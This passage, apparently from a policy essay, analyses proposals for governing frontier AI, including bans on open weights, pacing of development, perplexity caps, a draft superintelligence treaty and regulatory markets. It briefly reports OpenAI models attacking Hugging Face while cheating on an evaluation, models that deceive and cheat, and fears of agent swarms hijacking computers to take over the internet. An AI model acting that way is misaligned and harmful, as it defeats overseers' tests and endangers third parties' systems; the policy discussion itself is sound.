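Depending on its wording, a law could forbid open release without mentioning it. The Paris Declaration, for example, contains a promise of shutdown mechanisms. If a regulator made that promise law, an open-weight company could comply as long as the law covered only systems the company itself runs. If it covered every copy in the world, the company could comply only by never publishing the weights. Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI, which both publish weights, signed the declaration, presumably taking the promise to cover only systems they run.

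An effective ban on open release would probably help the largest developers more than any other duty in these proposals. Start-ups that build on downloaded models would lose most, and the companies that sell access to hosted models would gain.

Of these rules, the requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model has the strongest safety justification. Supporters argue that some models may turn out to be dangerous, and that misjudging a model is worst when nobody can withdraw it. Exempting open-weight models altogether would leave that danger unaddressed.

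Some rules would fall between a ban and an exemption. Governments could forbid open release only above a capability threshold for, say, help with biological weapons. They could let a developer publish a model's weights after hosting the model and monitoring its use for a set period. They could also require cloud companies that run downloaded models for customers to do the monitoring, though users with enough hardware could avoid it by running the models themselves.

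If a threshold stays fixed while hosted models keep improving, open models will reach it and stop there, and their lag, now some months, will grow every year. Start-ups that depend on open models would fall behind too.

### Who writes the rules and who can change them

Large developers have unusual access to the governments discussing AI rules. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups to the G7 summit in June 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, national leaders discussed regulation with technology executives over a working lunch. A new AI for Good Global Commission also pairs chief executives with heads of state. Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (September 2026) noted that the Call for Control echoed Anthropic's proposal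 for a global body.

Two days after the Call appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that both considered voluntary restraint insufficient and that Amodei wanted enforceable global frameworks. Altman was one of the few executives the Council had invited to speak, but he rejected the idea that a few technology executives should decide the safeguards for everyone.

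Governments can hardly write rules for frontier models without consulting the people who build them, so access alone doesn't show capture. Better evidence would be a clause that costs the leading developers little, costs their rivals a lot and adds little safety, such as a requirement to run the exact tests that one large laboratory already runs. The Paris Declaration, though not binding so far, has a mild version of this problem. It ties independent evaluation to existing practices, which at the frontier are likely to be the largest laboratories' own.

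Supporters of common rules can point out that six of the nine companies that signed in Paris, including Hugging Face and Mistral AI, are not among the largest developers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was also due to brief the Security Council, according to Roytburg. These signatures count against the idea that only the leaders want common commitments. They are weaker evidence of support for binding rules, because signing a declaration without penalties commits a company to little. Several of the six are also worth billions of dollars, and the signatories can't include the companies that an entry barrier could hurt most, because those companies don't exist yet.

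A rule that harms small firms is harder to correct once it is in a treaty. A parliament can amend its own law, but under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Suppose that 60 states adopt the $20 million rule without an exemption and 40 of them later agree to add one. A small developer that sells in all 60 countries must still bear the full cost in the other 20.

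Delay does the most damage when the treaty contains a fixed number. A capability threshold set at today's frontier would cover only a few very large companies. As training becomes cheaper, small firms will reach the same level, and a duty meant for the largest companies will apply to them unless the parties raise the threshold. Kratsios cited nuclear power as a warning, describing it as a source of abundance left unrealised for decades. He did not blame a treaty, so the comparison supports caution about excessive rules in general. Drafters can reduce the risk by putting the numbers in an annex that the parties can change without ratifying a new treaty, but states must then accept limits that may change after they join.

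### The US government's objections

American officials have objected to binding international rules on grounds of competition, sovereignty and the national lead in AI, often in the same speech. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios argued, without offering evidence, that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries.

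He spent far more of the speech on sovereignty. He said that governance of AI "must be local" and that countries should not join international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". He had also rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN in September 2025 (Axios, 2025). A year later he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

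President Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before that Council meeting. He objected on grounds of sovereignty, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also appealed to America's lead, saying "We're leading now over China by a lot" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026), and refused to "stifle growth". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) likewise treats China's diplomacy on AI rules as a danger to that lead.

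In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called for "innovation sovereignty" as the American alternative, defining it as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He was speaking at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that secures supplies for building AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) also quotes the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, dismissing the "myth of AI global governance".

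Innovation sovereignty is not a defence of open entry. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay from the same week, Helberg argues that countries should not build their own versions of existing AI systems. He says competition for existing products is more often "the graveyard of growth" than a source of prosperity, and he praises the inventor who "faces no competition at all". He predicts that American firms will "stand alone at the frontier" and keep the large profits there, an outcome that a critic of regulatory capture would object to.

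The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the US put to its partners at the summit and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, is friendlier to newcomers. It supports fair competition, start-ups, tools that "lower barriers to entry", and both open and closed models, and it does not reject global rules. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), 35 countries signed the summit's declaration. The newspaper's list of Pax Silica members includes Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which also signed the Call for Control in September.

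The US government accepts some control of AI but opposes an international body with authority over American companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" that month. An executive order asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump told the UN that American law enforcement would rein in the sector if necessary. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the US has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

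Each objection would need a different answer. Exempting developers below $500 million would answer much of the competition objection, but an international body would still have authority over the largest American firms. Passing the same duties as an American law would remove the sovereignty objection, but small American developers would face the same costs as under a treaty. A treaty would answer the worry about national lead only if it bound Chinese developers as tightly as American ones and the US government trusted the inspections, and even that might not satisfy a government that expects to win the race.

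## The case that rivalry at the frontier must itself be limited

Some supporters of a treaty think the main danger is the contest to build the most capable model, and that equal testing duties would not remove it. If every developer ran the same tests and then raced at full speed, the race would be fair but might still produce systems that nobody could control. Gan's model gives this view some support, since extra safety work in the model did far more good when combined with a common limit on research.

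In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on the race between AI developers. Others want stricter limits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, calls on every country to license AI systems before development and to halt the most dangerous kinds of work. The proposals below range from slowing the race to ending it.

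### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which, according to Fortune (2026), were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

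His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of its rivals.
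2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that parts of this are legally difficult without government support, and there is already a lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow down.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Most competition would survive. Companies would still compete on price, applications and reliability, and on safety, which Amodei has long wanted to make a selling point. They would also compete on capability, because pacing, as he uses the term, does not halt training. The second step would only stop a company from winning by improving its models faster than the agreed rate.

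China limits how much the first two steps can achieve. Amodei argues that if careful companies refuse to build the technology, authoritarian powers may end up with it. He also says coordinated pacing could buy time without giving up the American lead. But suppose American developers are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese catch up after 16 months, at a level the Americans would otherwise have reached in eight. The Americans have gained eight months for safety work, which equals the lead they started with. A gentler slowdown would spread the same eight months over a longer period.

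Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of some months is too short for that, so the rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow China down. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' models and might slow down when the leaders do.

### Evolving limits

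Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose that developers agree on levels of capability that none may pass without permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on 30 November 2026, rests on two principles: limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The essay also praises commercial competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

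Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes's criticism is fair to the text as written but too harsh on the idea, since a limit that can be raised may still hold for years.

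For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, *p*₂ to the second, and so on through *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

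Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability that models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers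 to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

There may be little time to agree on a limit to rivalry at the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

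### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company by publishing its loss curve too and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for good answers and actions. As an example, the Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

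Kaplan expects that developers who capped only loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), adds that loss is easy to game, because a developer could make a model worse at predicting text while barely harming the abilities that matter.

The record supports Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the improvement in OpenAI's models until late 2025. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast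 as the best open-weight models did overall. If that held for the leading closed models, which is uncertain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be useful, but it wouldn't limit how capable models could eventually become.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, but the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. For this reason, Davidmanheim expects a naive comparison to place Anthropic's models closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Measuring the loss per character would solve the tokenization problem. The developers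 would also need a common test text, and an outside party would have to keep it secret so that no model is trained on it.

Under a perplexity cap, companies would still compete on price, applications, reliability, safety and much of capability. Only a limit that also used other measurements, as Pachocki proposes, would end competition at the frontier.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

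The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, would restrict AI developers by law instead of relying on agreement between companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since named a narrower ban, only on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

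How much competition would remain depends on the list of precursor traits. If the list covered only systems more capable than today's, companies could keep competing on price, applications and reliability with the models they have. If Reason's headline is right, some current products would disappear too, and competition would shift to older or weaker models. The narrower ban would leave the most room for competition, because companies could still improve their models as long as people did the research.

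The bill would be a national law, so no other country would have to ratify it. Congress could keep foreign models out of the American market, but it could not stop a laboratory in China from training them. If the ban passed alone, it would end the race among American developers but leave other countries to continue racing, unless it served as a first step to an international agreement.

### A treaty against superintelligence

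The most severe proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States that joined would have to prevent its development and any activity that materially advances towards it. The drafters describe the draft's numbers as guesses and say they are not experts in international law.

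The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report first; a new international agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agency authorises an exception |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

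The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the limit for a new model. The limit would therefore end competition to train a better frontier model.

Within 120 days, the draft would also require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A secret run at the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 H100s about two years, even if they ran perfectly at the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second per chip. Small laboratories could still do small experiments unsupervised, because at that rate the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

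The draft also restricts research into methods for building frontier models. Without this restriction, better algorithms would let a developer get more out of the same chips, and the limits on training would gradually become less effective. Stein-Perlman makes a similar criticism of perplexity caps. If companies keep discovering better methods while the cap holds, China could steal them and probably end the slowdown at once.

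A council of 15 states would oversee the agency. It would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but each state would have one vote. In an emergency, the agency's director could change the training limits immediately for 30 days. Enforcement would extend to states outside the treaty. They could not have the most important AI chips, and members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in those states. The annotations compare the creation of a superintelligence by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. This departs sharply from ordinary treaties, which create no duties for states that have not joined.

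Below the frontier, companies could still compete on price, reliability and applications, using existing models and small new ones. The council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow exceptions in fields such as medical technology or self-driving cars. In those fields, a company might gain more by winning an exception than by making a better product.

### Followers under a common ceiling

A limit on capability can help companies that are behind or prevent them from catching up. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a capability index, a follower scores 84, and both gain 2 points a month. The follower is then eight months behind.

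| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 148 | 132 | 16 |
| Common ceiling at 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Nobody may improve on its current model | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Ceiling at 110, which only the leader may pass after nine months | 140 | 110 | 30 |

Under the common ceiling, the leader has to stop after five months and the follower catches up eight months later. A freeze preserves the gap. The last rule nearly doubles the gap, and a system of evolving limits could do the same unintentionally. If passing a threshold requires proof of safeguards, the company with the largest safety team will probably produce that proof first. Governments could avoid this by raising the ceiling for everyone at the same time, after the first company to qualify has shared its safety methods.

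The draft treaty's training limits come closest to a freeze. They would stop a new company from training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP but wouldn't withdraw the larger models that established companies already have. Open weights would reduce this effect, since a new company could download an existing model and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

Even if companies had equally capable models, the leader would keep its advantages in customers, brand and computing capacity. But customers would probably pay less if several suppliers offered the same capability.

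Safety suffers when rivals catch up. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be careful only to the extent that it is ahead. A ceiling that brings five developers level would remove that lead, so the race could be closest just when the ceiling rises. The limits would then have to be enforceable at every step, because no developer would have a lead that allowed it to be cautious.

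### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and therefore objects to letting the companies design their own restraint. He considers Amodei sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its IPO. A slower race does benefit the leader, as the freeze in the table shows.

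Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator working at Anthropic for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from the company's investors. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, more than bank supervision.

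The White House Accord gives Amodei's worry some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI is also continuing the kind of work that alarms Amodei. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, partly to help make AI safe.

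Amodei can reply that he wants governments to impose the first step on every frontier developer and to support the second. A government could also pay the evaluators from a levy on developers and bar them for, say, two years from joining a company they had inspected. That would answer much of the objection to embedded evaluators, but not the objection to companies choosing the limits. A public body should therefore choose the measure and the limit, even if only the companies have the data to advise it. The American bill and the draft treaty already give that decision to governments.

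### Whether a halt comes too late

Balakrishnan thinks rivalry and money have made it too late for a halt. As a forecast about the draft treaty, that is hard to dispute, because the treaty would need both the United States and China, and President Trump has rejected far weaker international rules.

That argument is weaker against pacing, which lets training continue. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when first proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have something to study with the extra time. Rivalry can also be a reason for an agreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A common rule would have restrained its rivals too.

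### The cost of delay

Slowing AI also delays the benefits it could bring people. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 15 million more deaths, or 0.19% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would do this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction.

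The same calculation is much less favourable to a long halt. To justify thirty years without the benefits, a halt would have to reduce the risk by about 5.6 percentage points, and later years of research may add less safety than the first. Exceptions for medical technology would reduce the loss if models small enough to be safe could also find the cures.

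## The case for shared standards without a global treaty

A global treaty on AI would be hard to conclude even if it required only tests and did not halt development. Some people who want AI safety rules therefore propose shared standards instead. Governments could agree on how to test models without ratifying a treaty, and each could enforce the tests through its own laws. Developers would keep competing on capability and price, because these proposals would mostly require evidence of safety and would not set a common pace of development.

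### Objections to the treaty form

Countries disagree about what a safe model is, as McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. They cite research that found no agreement on this even within most countries. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should. American testers could adopt the same percentages, but they would be very unlikely to adopt the same forbidden questions, since Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The disagreement matters much less for a narrow danger such as models helping strangers with biological weapons, which neither government wants.

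McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and companies refused to give even the first AI safety institutes early access to theirs. The two also argue that international rules will never bind authoritarian states, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. This is a serious objection to limits on capability, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but a weaker one to testing, which protects a country from its own developers' mistakes whatever its rivals do.

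They conclude that the United States should stay ahead and accept no formally binding constraints, partly because they estimate the danger to be low. In January 2025 they wrote that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and they mentioned fears about cyberattacks without answering them. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A reader can share their doubts about treaties and still want common tests, because none of those doubts applies to a national regulator inspecting a company in its own country.

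Treaties are also slow. The Council of Europe's feasibility study dates from 2020, and its convention is still not in force. A slow treaty may preserve technical mistakes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and noted that the threshold would need adjusting as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a model as able as one at the original threshold would need only about 6 × 10²² operations and would escape the rule. A parliament could lower the threshold faster than the parties to a treaty could.

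Hadfield and Clark point out that regulators began trying to harmonise the rules for medical devices in 1992 and had not succeeded after twenty years, largely because governments could not coordinate the necessary changes to their laws. Because that effort was voluntary and involved no treaty, its failure counts against any plan that needs many countries to adopt the same rules, with or without a treaty.

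### Common tests through a network of institutes

Agreeing on measurement methods is easier than agreeing on laws. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists the network's members as institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

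The guidance covers how evaluators choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability, score the answers and keep records. These choices can change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a dangerous task on each independent attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one who allows ten will see at least one success 89% of the time. With shared methods, customers and regulators can compare rival models fairly, and a new developer can learn in advance how evaluators will test its product.

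The members plan to work next on tests for agents, and Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems instead of models alone. Countries that signed a treaty today would have to guess the answers to questions these institutes are still working on.

The United States belongs to the network even though its government rejects global governance of AI, probably because membership commits it to little. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". China is not a member. The network's aims can change with its members' politics. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as part of a renewed focus on measurement. Governments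 still have to decide which test results make a model too dangerous to release, and the network cannot make developers run the tests.

### How developers have kept the Seoul commitments

If no law requires the tests, they depend on developers keeping voluntary promises under commercial pressure. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best evidence so far of whether they will. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies made these commitments at the summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

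Most of the leading developers have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers nine developers, seven of which had signed. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but China's Z.ai and France's Mistral AI had not two years after the summit.

A published framework may commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if every developer became a little more reckless, none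 would break its commitment. Low scores are natural in a young field, as Stelling and colleagues accept, and they graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Promises to pause have fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments of its own with industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

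The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its grades are matters of judgment, but anyone can read the changed pledges in the companies' own documents. The changes fit the two-firm example well. Most companies kept their promise to publish a framework because doing so requires little of them, but several rewrote their promise to pause because pausing would lose them customers. The premise that voluntary commitments hold under commercial pressure therefore looks false for pausing, the commitment that matters most. A company that will pause only if its rivals do needs a common rule before it will act.

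A law can make the frameworks binding, but it has to specify what they contain. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, so a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead sets criteria that a signatory's framework must meet.

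### National law that reaches foreign developers

A government can apply its rules to every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies outside the country, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check that they comply before launching a product in South Korea.

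The EU's AI Act works the same way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%". Signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined. The three Chinese developers in the index have taken no public position.

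Such laws can influence other countries without those countries having to ratify them. Trager and colleagues point out that the EU's privacy law influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

The power to set conditions depends on how much a market is worth. McBride and Thierer complain that EU regulation has led numerous AI companies to withhold models from European consumers. Each company that stays away leaves customers with fewer suppliers. Separate national laws also multiply costs. If ten countries each required their own $2 million test, a developer selling in all ten would pay $20 million, compared with $2 million if they all accepted a single common test. The institutes' shared methods would make it easier for countries to accept a common test.

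Control over market access gives a government little leverage over a model that nobody sells in its market. A developer can use a powerful system inside its own laboratory or supply it to an army. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the laws the paper covers.

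### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, want regulators to compete too. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, while industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide what society should tolerate. Their scheme divides the work:

1. A government sets the outcome that it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
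2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
4. The government audits the regulators, and can suspend or revoke a licence if the results are poor.

In the example for frontier models, the outcome is high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain biological toxins, even when skilled people try to get around its safeguards. Government-appointed experts would judge which testing companies could provide that confidence. The companies would compete on cost and efficiency and would have a reason to invent better tests.

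The scheme could also make it easier to sell in several countries, even if those countries don't share a law. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups of people fairly. The countries' choices below are invented.

| Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of training data (regulators 1 to 3) | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
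| Statistical tests of results (regulators 4 to 6) | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| Reviews by panels of people (regulator 7) | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. A company that prefers regulator 1 must either give up selling in the Emirates or hire a second regulator there. Each country keeps its own fairness targets, and a new company can reach several markets through one regulator.

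The scheme suits facial recognition better than frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that a type of AI developed by only two or three companies will not bring in enough business for several regulators to compete. Three companies now have the strongest public models. A government could give regulators more clients by also covering smaller developers, but those developers would then bear the cost of regulation.

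### Whether private regulators would compete by being lenient

A developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark take this danger seriously and cite two failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the government did not formally oversee credit rating agencies, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and spent far too little on supervision.

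Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is the threat that a private regulator will lose its licence. Suppose a regulator has four clients that each pay $5 million a year, and that it could attract two more by being lenient. Its income would rise from $20 million to $30 million. If getting caught by the government meant earning nothing that year, leniency would raise its expected income unless the chance of getting caught was above one third. A lower chance would deter a regulator that also cared about its income in later years. Hadfield and Clark add that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that honest regulators have a reason to expose competitors that cheat.

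The safeguard works best where harm is common enough to count. A government would soon notice if self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crashed more often than those overseen by another. But if a lax regulator allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one, and its record would look as good as a strict regulator's. For such risks, the government has to test the regulators. It could give each of them a model with a known dangerous ability and see which ones find it. This would require more skilled government staff than the scheme otherwise needs. A government could instead assign regulators to developers, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

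### Certifying states instead of companies

A country that accepts another's tests has to trust the regulator that supervised them. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization as a basis for that trust. It would set minimum standards with national regulators, then certify each state whose laws and enforcement met them. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states and refuse to export advanced chips to those states.

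Trager and colleagues propose combining national law with supervision by an international organization. National regulators would license the developers of large models and the operators of data centres, and would inspect their own companies, so a state with leading laboratories would not have to admit foreign inspectors. A small state could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf. They think the arrangement needs no treaty powers, because states would seek certification to keep their access to trade. They cite Hoffman and colleagues' *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), which found that agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to work.

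The organization could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that broke the rules would then be punished automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas under most agreements governments have to find the political will to punish. However, if a few large markets left, others might follow.

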